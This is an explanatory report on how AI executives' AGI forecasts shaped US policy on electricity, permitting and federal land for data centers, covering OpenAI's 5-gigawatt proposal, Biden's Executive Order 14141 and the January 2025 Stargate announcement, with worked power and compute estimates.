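# AI executives' AGI forecasts and US policy on energy, permitting and data centers

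## What AGI forecasts have to do with electricity and permits

Since 2024 the heads of leading American AI companies have told two presidential administrations that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a few years away, and that the country must quickly build data centers, power plants and transmission lines to have it. A data center is one or more buildings that house computer servers and their cooling equipment. The latest federal step came on December 3, 2026, when the White House published *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

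In its simplest form the argument has five premises:

1. AGI is near.
2. Building it will take much more computing than companies have now.
3. That computing will take a great deal of electricity.
4. American permits and grid connections are too slow to deliver the electricity in time.
5. Whoever builds first gains a lasting advantage.

The conclusion is that Washington should clear the way, and soon.

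Any one of the five premises could be false even if the other four are true. AGI could be close and still need less computing than expected, if researchers find more efficient ways to build it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, expects more sudden efficiency gains like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, though it takes them as a sign of continued growth. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also states the middle of the argument well, treating electricity as the tightest limit on American computing capacity, ahead of chips.

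Even if electricity is the limit, permits may not be the main cause. CSIS reports that gas turbine makers have such a long backlog that a developer who ordered a turbine in 2025 was unlikely to have a running plant before 2030. Faster permits would not shorten that backlog. *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also cites a shortage of electricians and waits of about three years for American-made transformers and circuit breakers.

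The claim that being first brings a lasting advantage usually gets the least support. David Turk, deputy energy secretary under President Biden, told a House committee in April 2025 that the United States was in a global AI race and that "the stakes are too high for us to lose," according to the *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony*. But if a rival can catch up in a year, the advantage lasts only a year, so the claim needs a reason why the gap would stay open.

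The grid problem remains even if AGI is decades away. Turk attributed the growth in electricity demand to new factories, electric vehicles and electric heating, as well as to AI.

### Terms and scale

AGI here means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Companies define it differently, so a forecast of its arrival means little without knowing which definition it uses. Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI" for systems that perform at or above the level of a Nobel laureate in most disciplines and can work on their own for hours, days or weeks.

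Developers train a model by feeding it vast amounts of data so that it picks up patterns. They train the largest models mostly inside single data centers, where they can link enormous numbers of chips together, so training needs a huge supply of power at a few places. Using the finished model, called inference, takes far less power per task, but the tasks add up, and inference works best from many smaller sites near the users. Anthropic reports that many experts expect inference to use at least as much energy as training in the coming years. If so, perhaps half of the power that AI companies want would go to serving customers rather than building AGI.

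A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. An average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so one gigawatt could supply about 800,000 homes. Anthropic expected to need a 5-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2028. That is as much power as about four million homes use, and more than the country's largest nuclear plants produce (4 to 4.5 gigawatts).

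Gigawatts measure power at a given moment, while energy used over a year is usually measured in terawatt-hours. One gigawatt of continuous power for a year equals just under nine terawatt-hours. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), reports that American data centers of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption. That is an average of about 22 gigawatts.

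### What a data center needs before it can run

The durations below are Anthropic's, except for the wait in northern Virginia, which comes from CSIS.

| Step | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and other land-use permits | City or county, sometimes the state | Often several years |
| Federal environmental review | The federal agency whose land or approval the project needs | Can take years |
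| New transmission line | State utility commissions along the route | More than ten years on average, from start to completion |
| Connecting a power plant to the grid | Utility or regional grid operator | Four to six years |
| Connecting the data center to the grid | Utility or transmission owner | Up to seven years in northern Virginia |
| Building a gigawatt-scale data center | The developer | Up to two years |

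Anthropic wants faster approvals and so has an incentive to emphasize long delays, but it took most of these figures from outside research. A bigger problem is that some of the research is not about data centers. Anthropic's evidence on zoning comes from a survey of wind and solar developers. The four-to-six-year figure for power plants uses data only through the end of 2022, before federal regulators changed the procedure. JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* reports that a House committee has since heard a longer range of five to ten years for connecting new facilities.

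The rows can't simply be added up, because a developer can wait for a grid connection while building, and can start operating at partial capacity with some generators on site. The other approvals generally have to come before construction starts, so a data center that takes two years to build and is meant to open in 2028 needed its permits by 2026.

Most data centers occupy a single site, so they fall mainly under state and local authority. The typical local approvals cover zoning, conditional use, building, noise, traffic and grading, according to LexBlog, a legal news site. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) notes that no federal permit applies to every project.

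The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review a project's environmental effects before approving it, so it applies only to projects that need federal approval. A developer needs that approval to build on federal land, fill in protected wetlands, run a new interstate gas pipeline to the site or open a nuclear plant. A data center on private land that buys its power from the local utility may not need a NEPA review.

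Other federal laws apply more widely, but state officials often administer them. Under the Clean Air Act, for instance, state or local agencies issue most of the permits that new sources of pollution need before construction. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, and its environmental department listed 184 such permits for them, the great majority for backup diesel engines.

New high-voltage transmission lines take the longest to complete. A line needs approval from every jurisdiction in its path, as the advocacy group Americans for a Clean Energy Grid notes, so a single state can stop a project that its neighbors want. SunZia, which carries New Mexico wind power to Arizona and California, went through nearly two decades of permitting and lawsuits (St. John, 2026, *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*).

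Congress tried to give the federal government a way around this in 2005. The Energy Department could designate corridors where the grid was congested, and inside them the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets, could approve a line that a state had held up for more than a year. Two court rulings greatly weakened this power. One held in 2009 that FERC could step in only where a state had failed to act, not where it had rejected a line. The other threw out the department's first two corridors in 2011. Congress revised the power in 2021, and by the end of 2024 the department had narrowed a list of ten possible corridors to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* (2026), it had still designated none of them by April 2026, so FERC could not use its power.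 The law of December 2026 is meant to change that.

**Interconnection** is the approval and equipment needed to connect a power plant or a large customer to the grid. Power plants wait in a queue for a study of whether they would endanger the system, and then for any upgrades found necessary. FERC has set the terms for plants since 2003. Large customers such as data centers may go through a similar study, but there is no standard federal process for them. The transmission line's owner usually studies the largest customers, and the local utility studies the rest.

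The delay in connecting new data centers comes from a few hours of peak demand each year. Lawson and colleagues explain that the existing system has enough power and wires for new customers most of the time. Planners size it for the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights, when a new data center could overload it. If the utility finds that risk, the customer waits for new plants or lines, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center itself. A data center that agreed to cut its use at those times could perhaps connect sooner. Not all data centers can do this. Google has warned that services such as Search and Maps, and cloud customers in healthcare, need high reliability.

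### How little of this the president controls

A president who accepts all five premises can order few of the policies they imply. The Federal Power Act leaves the siting of most power plants to the states, which also hold most authority over transmission routes. State or local regulators set the electricity prices that households and businesses pay. FERC's authority over wholesale electricity does not reach most of Texas, because the Texas grid does not exchange power with its neighbors. This gap is large, since Texas and Virginia together would hold 34% of the country's data-center capacity in 2030, according to a CSIS projection based on industry data.

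The president does control federal land and federal agencies. A developer who builds on federal land needs a NEPA review instead of state and local land-use permits. Anthropic considers this worthwhile because the federal government can speed up its own reviews, while its means of speeding up state and local permits "are limited." The Energy Department can also form partnerships with private transmission companies and, by its own reading of the law, approve their lines in place of state regulators.

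Anthropic presents two emergency powers as last resorts. The Defense Production Act lets the president put orders that serve national defense ahead of others, and Anthropic argues that this could in some circumstances cover grid connections. A section of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections when demand jumps suddenly, but the secretary would have to renew each order every 90 days.

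People disagree about how far such presidential powers could override county zoning. *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls on Congress to state explicitly that a president cannot use them to override local rules on data centers. The proposal suggests that not everyone agrees the law already forbids this.

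### Three different forecasts

People arguing about AI and electricity often confuse three predictions: when AGI will arrive, how much power AI will use, and how much power a particular developer will request from a particular utility. Different people make these predictions, and evidence for one may not support another.

An AGI forecast predicts when machines will have certain abilities, but not how much electricity they will need. Estimating that requires assumptions about how much computing AGI takes, how efficient the chips will be and how many companies will try to build it at once. Even if AGI arrives on schedule, it could use less power than planned. Power use could also rise sharply without AGI if enough people use ordinary AI products.

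Numerical forecasts of AI's power use have changed quickly. Anthropic collected several for 2028. A 2023 estimate from Schneider Electric, an equipment maker, put AI's needs at 14 to 19 gigawatts worldwide. By 2025, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated 117 gigawatts, at least six times as much.

The forecasts differ partly because they count different things. One 2024 forecast of 56 gigawatts for the United States left out cooling, which takes about 40% of a typical data center's electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's range of 74 to 132 gigawatts covered all American data centers, not just those for AI.

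Capacity is also easily confused with actual use. The same Berkeley study projected that data centers would consume 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, an average of 37 to 66 gigawatts over the year. That is half the capacity figure, because data centers do not run at full capacity all the time. Anyone who compares one study's gigawatts with another's terawatt-hours can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

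Later studies have not narrowed the range of estimates much. Lawson and colleagues cite two 2026 projections for 2030: 521 to 843 terawatt-hours from Berkeley, and roughly 380 to 790 from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. They attribute the uncertainty largely to how widely Americans will adopt AI and how the hardware and software will change.

A developer that asks a utility for a grid connection may never build the data center. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, reported interest from data centers totaling more than 60 gigawatts in its territory, of which just over 13 were in advanced planning, according to the Congressional Research Service. PPL's warning of a 6-gigawatt shortage assumed that all 13 would come online. Projects with firm schedules can also be delayed. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60% of the data-center capacity due in the next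 one to two years to open on time, according to Lawson and colleagues.

Requests matter because planners act on them. According to figures Turk gave Congress, national forecasts of five-year growth in peak demand from all sources rose from 23 to 128 gigawatts in two years. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, counts projected data centers when it decides which transmission lines its region needs. It justified a planned 67-mile line in Maryland partly by data-center demand beyond what it had originally anticipated. If the data centers behind such a line never open, the line still has to be paid for. Regulators call the unrecovered part of the cost a stranded cost, and the households and businesses that pay electricity bills, known as ratepayers, can end up covering it.

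## 2024 to early January 2025: the request for 5-gigawatt data centers and Biden's order on federal land

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that AGI, meaning AI that could completely automate remote jobs, would arrive by about 2027, and vastly superhuman AI about a year later. He based the 2027 date on past trends in computing, spending and algorithms. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he estimated how much electricity would be needed if those trends continued.

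A cluster is a group of chips connected to train one model together. Aschenbrenner started with the cluster that trained GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, had been growing about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold every two years. He assumed the largest cluster would grow at the same rate until 2030. He measured clusters in H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, and converted other chips to H100 equivalents according to their speed.

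| Year | Largest cluster, in H100s | Cost | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | The Hoover Dam or a large reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | A small or medium-sized state |
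| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | More than 20% of US electricity production |

Each row describes a single cluster. Aschenbrenner expected companies to need many more chips for inference and for competing clusters. He roughly estimated that AI worldwide would use as much power in 2030 as the United States was producing in 2024.

Aschenbrenner calculated the power column by multiplying the number of chips by one kilowatt. An H100 draws 700 watts, and cooling, networking and storage bring the total to about 1,400, according to an estimate he took from the research firm SemiAnalysis. He rounded down to 1,000 and used that for every year. At 1,400 watts, his 2028 cluster would need 14 gigawatts instead of 10. If chips did twice as much work per watt as he assumed, it would need 5. He thought the remaining gains in efficiency were limited, and his forecast depends heavily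 on the further assumption that companies would respond to any breakthrough by doing more computing with the same power.

His AGI date falls between the rows for 2026 and 2028, where the trend gives a cluster of about 3 gigawatts. He thought AGI would probably need a cluster costing around $100 billion or less. His AGI forecast therefore did not depend on the 100-gigawatt cluster, which was for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turned out to be harder than he expected.

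Aschenbrenner called power probably the biggest constraint on supply and described the barriers to building in America as "entirely self-made." He blamed climate commitments, permits, utility regulation, FERC's rules for transmission lines and NEPA reviews. His remedies included exemptions from NEPA, federal permitting of transmission, federal authority to override utility regulation, and the use of federal land. He wanted the clusters to run on natural gas if necessary. He calculated that supplying 100 gigawatts would take about 1,200 new wells and about $100 billion worth of power plants. If the United States did not build, he expected the clusters to go to Middle Eastern monarchies, which could seize them or let China steal the models.

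There may be enough gas, but Aschenbrenner conceded that turbines would be the harder part. He still thought efficient gas plants could be built in about two years. CSIS's later account of the turbine backlog suggests he was too optimistic, and the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, wrote in 2025 that the largest manufacturer, GE Vernova, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Aschenbrenner also noted in passing that finding power would be much easier if developers could spread one training run across many sites. In January 2025, the White House's *AI Assessment* reported that some developers were already training large models this way.

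### From training compute to gigawatts

Two equations connect the size of a model's training run to the size of its power supply:

*operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds*

*power = chips × watts per chip*

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it reaches during training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so the fraction is well below one.

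Suppose a company trains one model at a 5-gigawatt site for 100 days. The calculation needs these assumptions:

- The whole site works on this one model at full power.
- Each chip takes 1,400 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.
- Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, roughly the top speed of an H100 in a number format common in training.
- Utilization is 40%.

At 1,400 watts per chip, 5 billion watts would power about 3.6 million chips, some 360 times the size of the GPT-4 cluster in Aschenbrenner's table. Multiplying 3.6 million chips by 10^15 operations per second, by 0.4 and by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days gives about 1.2 × 10^28 operations. The run would consume 12 terawatt-hours, about 6% of what all American data centers used in 2024.

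With Aschenbrenner's 1,000 watts per chip, the same site would hold 5 million chips and perform 1.7 × 10^28 operations. A company could also halve the power it needs by training for 200 days, or reduce it with more efficient chips or better utilization. The power needed to meet a training compute target therefore depends on the chips' efficiency, their utilization and the length of training.

The growth rate matters even more, because it compounds. Aschenbrenner used 3.2-fold a year. The Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (2024) reported that training compute for the most capable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, or fourfold a year. Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House's work on AI infrastructure under Biden, cited four- to fivefold a year. Over four years, compute would grow about 100-fold at Aschenbrenner's rate, 256-fold at the Institute's and 625-fold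 at the top of Della Rocca's range. If chips and training times stayed the same, a 100-megawatt cluster in 2024 would become a 10-gigawatt cluster in 2028 at the lowest rate and a 62-gigawatt cluster at the highest.

Neither equation contains the amount of computing that AGI requires. Aschenbrenner had to supply that from his own judgment.

### The September 2024 meeting and OpenAI's document

In March 2024, Microsoft was already rumored to be considering a $100 billion, 5-gigawatt data center for OpenAI, called Stargate. In June, John Ketchum, chief executive of the power company NextEra Energy, said that some technology companies had asked him to find sites that could support 5 gigawatts of demand.

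On September 12, 2024, senior officials met with 12 industry leaders at the White House. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the heads of the power companies AES and Exelon. The guest list published by the White House (2024) includes no consumer advocates, environmental groups or state utility regulators, although states control most of the approvals involved. On October 4, public-interest organizations expressed concern about the meeting in a letter to Biden, which the National Consumer Law Center (2024) posted.

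OpenAI executives had spent months talking to officials about a plan to invest tens of billions of dollars in data centers, power, transmission and chip factories, according to Bloomberg's *White House Launches AI Data Center Task Force with Industry Experts* (2024). The talks also covered whether foreign investment in the plan would create national security problems.

After the meeting, the administration set up a task force to coordinate policy on AI data centers across the government. The Permitting Council, a federal body that tracks large projects, would work with developers on timetables for federal decisions. The Energy Department would advise developers on loans, grants, tax credits and reusing closed coal plant sites. The Army Corps of Engineers would look for existing general permits that could speed up construction. None of these steps required a new law. The largest technology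 companies also reaffirmed their climate commitments, which Aschenbrenner had listed as an obstacle three months earlier. The White House's account of the meeting discussed national security, jobs and clean power but did not mention AGI.

OpenAI then gave officials a document called *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), in which it described a single 5-gigawatt data center:

| Feature | OpenAI's estimate |
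|---|---|
| Floor space | 30 million square feet |
| AI chips | 2 million |
| Investment | $100 billion |
| Annual revenue | $40 billion |
| Construction workers | 14,000 |
| Permanent employees | 4,000 |

OpenAI was asking to put about as much capacity in one place as Microsoft had in all its data centers worldwide at the start of 2024. Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc* gave Microsoft's total as about 5 gigawatts.

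OpenAI's figures work out to 2,500 watts and $50,000 per chip. The cost is close to the Institute for Progress's figure of $45,000 per chip for a data center built with H100s. The power is nearly twice what an H100 needs, so OpenAI presumably had larger, later chips in mind. Each chip would have to be only about 1.8 times as fast as an H100 to match the 1.2 × 10^28 operations in the worked example.

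OpenAI wrote that it had estimated the size from "computational demand trends for frontier AI models," but it did not show the calculation or give a date for AGI. The document is mostly about jobs and China. *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* (Meyer, 2024), published in *Fortune*, linked the request to OpenAI's stated goal of building AI as intelligent as people.

OpenAI based its job estimates on building and running one such data center in each of 12 states, including Texas, California, Nevada and West Virginia. Construction would create or support from 33,000 jobs in New York to 44,000 in Texas. Once open, the data center would support from 32,000 jobs in West Virginia to 49,000 in Michigan, and would add $16 billion to $20 billion a year to a state's economy.

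Few of those jobs are at the data center. The Texas total of 48,279 consists of 4,000 employees, about 28,000 people working for suppliers and other businesses, and about 16,000 jobs supported by what all these workers spend. OpenAI got the last two numbers from IMPLAN, a commercial model that traces how money moves between industries. Such models generally do not account for what the workers would otherwise have been doing, so OpenAI's label, "net new jobs," is generous. The estimates for the operating data center also depend on the $40 billion in revenue, a figure from OpenAI's internal analysis. OpenAI left out any new power plants and chip factories, and called its totals intentionally low for that reason.

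OpenAI argued that investors had $175 billion in infrastructure funds waiting, and that the money would go either to projects backed by the United States and its allies or to projects backed by China. "There is no third option," it wrote. But there was a third option, and it often worried other advocates of American data centers. Aschenbrenner and the Institute for Progress both warned that American companies would build in the Gulf states, which had cheap energy and large investment funds. A data center in Abu Dhabi would not be a Chinese project, though it would raise its own security questions.

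### How firm was the number?

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* made the request public in late September. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the nuclear operator Constellation Energy, told Bloomberg he had heard that Altman was talking about five to seven data centers of 5 gigawatts each. That would total 25 to 35 gigawatts, compared with 96 gigawatts for all American nuclear plants. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans told Bloomberg that the company meant to start with one data center and perhaps expand later.

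Another unnamed source, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitched White House on multiple 5GW data centers*, said the document concerned only one potential facility and compared its effects in four states: Wisconsin, California, Texas and Pennsylvania. The version OpenAI later published covers 12 states. A source also said the 5-gigawatt figure was not definitive, calling it "illustrative of the level of scale we and many believe is needed." The document therefore gave officials precise job totals for an example data center rather than a plan for a particular site.

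Dominguez told Bloomberg, "I don't believe it's feasible as an engineer," and he considered it impossible on a schedule that would matter for national security. His company had just agreed to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft with 837 megawatts, about a sixth of 5 gigawatts. Ketchum was less negative. He said that sites for 1 gigawatt existed, but that finding one for 5 gigawatts would take some work and the power would have to come from a mix of wind, solar, batteries and a grid connection. Both men's companies sell electricity and stood to gain from the new demand, so the two had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

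In November, OpenAI (2024) answered a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was studying data centers. In its letter, *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth*, the company wrote that "economically transformative" AI models would use tens of gigawatts in the coming years and might require 100 gigawatts by 2030, 20 times its previous figure. That would be half of the roughly 200 gigawatts that OpenAI expected North America to add to the grid by then.

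Aschenbrenner also projected 100 gigawatts for 2030, but for one training cluster, while OpenAI's figure seems to cover AI models in general. OpenAI did not explain how it reached that figure, and its September document had cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of only 47 gigawatts of new capacity for all American data centers through 2030. In the letter, OpenAI also estimated that new power generation would need about $50 billion of investment through 2030, which doesn't fit well with 100 gigawatts. At Aschenbrenner's estimate of just under $1,000 per kilowatt for gas plants, which are among the cheaper options, that much capacity would cost about $100 billion.

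On regulation, OpenAI was far more cautious than its former employee. It wrote that it supported NEPA's goals but worried about the combined burden of many federal rules. It asked for grants, other financial incentives and regulatory reforms. It also acknowledged that transmission lines could take ten years or more, partly because states and utilities argue over which customers should pay for them, a dispute that has little to do with environmental review.

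### Executive Order 14141

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), offered private companies federal land on which to build data centers for frontier AI, meaning models that match or surpass the best of their time. It set this schedule:

| Date | Step |
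|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | The Defense and Energy Departments each identify at least three sites, if possible |
| March 15, 2025 | The Interior Department identifies land for clean power plants and, if possible, at least five zones for geothermal energy |
| March 31, 2025 | Companies can start competing for leases, with 30 days to submit proposals |
| June 30, 2025 | The two departments announce the winners |
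| End of 2025 | Agencies aim to have issued all construction permits |
| January 1, 2026 | Target for starting construction |
| December 31, 2027 | Target for running at full capacity |

The departments were to look for flat, stable ground near high-voltage lines and away from wetlands and areas with persistent air pollution. These criteria were partly meant to avoid permits. For instance, a site without protected waters would not need a wetlands permit, which the White House estimated could take up to two years.

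The schedule left almost no room for delay. It allowed two years for construction, about what Anthropic later estimated a data center of a gigawatt or more would need. Getting power in time was harder. In an assessment released with the order, the White House reported that power plants completed in 2023 had taken a median of five years from requesting a grid connection to operating. New transmission lines took four years on average, as did full environmental impact statements, although a 2023 law now set a two-year limit for the statements.

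Biden's order sought to shorten the wait for power by using projects that had already secured grid connections. The Energy Department would collect information on planned clean power plants that had signed a connection agreement but had not finished construction, and pass it to the winning companies. It would also look for fossil-fuel plants where a developer could add clean generators and use the existing connection. The Defense Department would study the general environmental effects of AI data centers once, and agencies would build on that study when reviewing each site instead of starting over. The plan was sensible, but it depended on finding enough suitable power projects near the chosen land.

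Each company had to obtain enough new clean generation to cover its data center's needs hour by hour, from plants that could deliver power to the site. It could not buy credits from a distant solar farm and run on gas at night. Gas plants qualified only if they captured and permanently stored at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

Companies had to pay all costs, including construction, transmission, environmental reviews, dismantling and a fair market price for the land. They also had to submit plans for keeping their projects from raising other customers' electricity bills. The energy secretary was to report within 180 days on how AI data centers affect electricity prices. Biden (2025) promised in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* that the effort would impose no new costs on American families.

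Companies had to meet federal security standards for their buildings, networks, supply chains and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Companies also had to disclose their investors, exclude any the government considered a security risk, and let the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, help evaluate their models for dangers. The government could use the models for national security at market rates or better.

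The order also set conditions on wages, American-made chips and access for small companies. It gave OpenAI much of what the company wanted on land and permits, but no new subsidy. It included the access to federal land that Aschenbrenner had wanted, but not the exemption from NEPA or the freedom to burn gas.

The clean-power condition would have added little to the companies' costs, and how soon the clean plants could open mattered more. The Institute for Progress calculated that a data center costs about $11,250 per chip per year when its construction is spread over four years, and that electricity adds only about 5%. Even if clean power had cost twice as much, the increase would have been around $560 per chip per year. Leaving installed chips idle for a year while waiting for power would have cost 20 times that.

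Few of them could open soon at this scale. In an interview published in ChinaTalk's *Energy*, Della Rocca said that nuclear power was unlikely to help before the 2030s. He was most enthusiastic about geothermal plants, which pump fluid through hot rock underground and use the heat to drive a turbine. Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress told the same interviewer that 5 gigawatts would take about 1,500 wells. American drillers had sometimes sunk that many new shale wells in one region in a year, but nobody had built a geothermal plant of the new type close to a gigawatt in size. Datta's goal was 2030. His colleague Tim Fist said that carbon capture could not be ready in time either. That left solar and wind with many batteries as the main way to meet the 2027 date.

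Raj Joshi of Moody's Ratings told Bisnow, a real-estate news outlet, that federal land would ease the permitting burden but that power would remain a key constraint. The activist group Demand Progress attacked the order.

### What the order's authors said about AGI

In the order's statement of purpose, Biden wrote of "powerful future systems" that adversaries might use against the United States and of competitors already racing to lead, but he gave no date for AGI. In the ChinaTalk interview, Della Rocca, who developed the order at the National Security Council, explained it in terms of computing. He said that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and that, even with more efficient chips, a leading training run would need gigawatts within a few years. It was the host, Jordan Schneider, who brought up AGI, suggesting that companies need not fear lawsuits under a later administration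 because within four years "we'll have AGI."

Della Rocca's argument is also a forecast, but it is easier to check than a forecast of AGI because anyone can count chips and measure power. He said more than once that it held only if the current way of training AI continued. He also said the schedule reflected when he expected leading developers to need such sites, so the companies' plans shaped the policy even without an agreed date for AGI.

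The White House could not examine those plans closely. Its assessment said that leading developers' internal forecasts were higher than the public ones, and that estimates varied widely partly because of a lack of visibility into companies' private plans. The highest public estimate it cited, from the bank Wells Fargo, was 652 terawatt-hours for AI in 2030. OpenAI's 100 gigawatts would come to 876 terawatt-hours if used continuously all year. The assessment also lists Goldman Sachs's forecast of AI demand as 400 terawatt-hours in a table and roughly 200 in the text below it, without explaining the difference.

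### Outside proposals

Think tanks had been working on similar ideas, but it is hard to show that their work led to the order. The Institute for Progress began its series on AI data centers in June 2024, the month Aschenbrenner published his essays, and promised a plan for building them in the United States. The series eventually included a set of policies for "5 GW Clusters in 5 Years." On December 17, 2024, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024) recommended much of what Biden signed four weeks later: competitive leases on federal land, with stricter security than ordinary data centers have. But reports that Biden intended to sign an order also surfaced that December, so officials may well have settled on the idea before they saw the memo.

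The best-known proposal, for "Special Compute Zones," came after the order. The Institute for Progress wanted the government to designate areas where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, eventually totaling tens or hundreds of gigawatts nationwide. The government would help finance new kinds of power plants and speed up permits. In return, companies would secure their models against foreign intelligence services. The institute argued that no company would pay for this security on its own, because the work would slow it down relative to competitors, but that faster access to power was valuable enough to persuade companies to do it.

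The order already offered federal land in exchange for security measures, and the institute said it took many of the right first steps. But the institute considered the security requirements too weak and the clean-power rule unrealistic, arguing that natural gas had to supply a large part of the power in the near term. It also objected that Biden had no full plan for speeding up the NEPA reviews required for projects on federal land.

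The institute proposed using the Defense Production Act to fix both the permits and the shortage of turbines. Datta explained that the president could require manufacturers to fill data centers' turbine orders first. This would help the data centers but would not increase the number of turbines, at least at first, so a utility that had ordered one for a growing city would have to wait longer.

The institute asked President Trump to issue a new order that dealt with these problems. According to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, he revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025. The first data center was due to reach full capacity more than two years later.

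## January 2025: the Stargate announcement and the energy emergency

In the weeks before President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, Sam Altman forecast twice, once in public and once to Trump, that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, which runs until January 2029.

### The interview and the phone call

Altman gave the public version in an interview that Bloomberg published on January 5. Keegan (2025) reported in *Altman* that he expected AGI during the new administration but had no precise definition of it. He wondered whether an AI would have to match the best people in a field, and how independently it would have to work. The closest he came to a test was whether a company could hire an AI as a remote employee "to be a great software engineer." He thought many people would call such an AI "AGI-ish."

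That is a lower bar than Aschenbrenner's, which required AI to do every remote job. A system that wrote excellent software but could not do a lawyer's or a biologist's work might meet the lower bar, and might need much less computing power. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, Altman also cited a new OpenAI model's score of 87.5% on the ARC-AGI challenge, where he said 85% was a pass. The challenge consists of small visual puzzles, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could do an engineer's job.

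When asked what the new administration could do for AI, Altman called for "U.S.-built infrastructure and lots of it." He said it was "wild" how difficult it had become to build power plants and data centers, and he blamed accumulated bureaucracy, according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman urges Trump to ease power plant, data center construction*. His favorite power source was nuclear fusion, and he was backing the fusion company Helion. Nobody was yet selling fusion power on a commercial scale, so it was unlikely to power an AGI expected by 2029.

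Altman repeated the forecast to Trump in a 25-minute phone call a few days before the inauguration. Three people familiar with the call told Kang and Metz, for the *New York Times* article *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*, that Altman said the industry would achieve AGI during the Trump administration. He also said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centers across the country in order to reach AGI before China.

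The three people are anonymous. The article paraphrases Altman instead of quoting him, so it is unclear whether he hedged the forecast or told Trump what he meant by AGI. The account is still credible because he had just told Bloomberg much the same thing.

Altman also had business reasons to make the call. *Behind the OpenAI-Oracle Pact, an Elon Musk Threat Loomed*, by Holmes, Gardizy and Efrati, reports that he was not getting enough server capacity from Microsoft at the end of 2024. He also faced a lawsuit from Elon Musk, who had grown close to Trump. A large data-center deal with the president's blessing would help with both problems. Altman may have believed his own forecast, but he had a strong incentive to present AGI as something Trump could achieve while in office.

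### What the four men said on January 21

On his first full day in office, Trump hosted Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle at the White House. They announced Stargate, a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI. It would start spending the first $100 billion immediately, according to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). The initial investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations.

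The speakers gave different reasons for the project. This summary follows the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025):

| Speaker | AGI | Jobs | Medicine | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Nothing | More than 100,000 "almost immediately" | Asked Altman how AI would help against cancer and other diseases | A competitor, and the place where the money would otherwise have gone |
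| Ellison | Nothing | Nothing | Better use of health records, blood tests for cancer, personal cancer vaccines made in 48 hours | Nothing |
| Son | "Coming very, very soon," with superintelligence to follow | Nothing | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| Altman | Glad that it would "get built here" | Hundreds of thousands | Diseases cured "at an unprecedented rate" | Nothing |

Only Son commented on when AGI would arrive, and he did not name a year. Altman did not repeat the timeline he had reportedly given Trump by phone. Trump never used the term "AGI" and gave no public sign that the forecast had impressed him. He talked mostly about investment, jobs and keeping the technology out of rivals' hands, and his one question to Altman was about medical research.

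The job figures were generous. By OpenAI's own September 2024 estimates, five $100 billion data centers would employ 90,000 people, including both construction workers and permanent staff. Any larger total has to include jobs at suppliers and other businesses. A company with one site under construction also could not create that many jobs "almost immediately."

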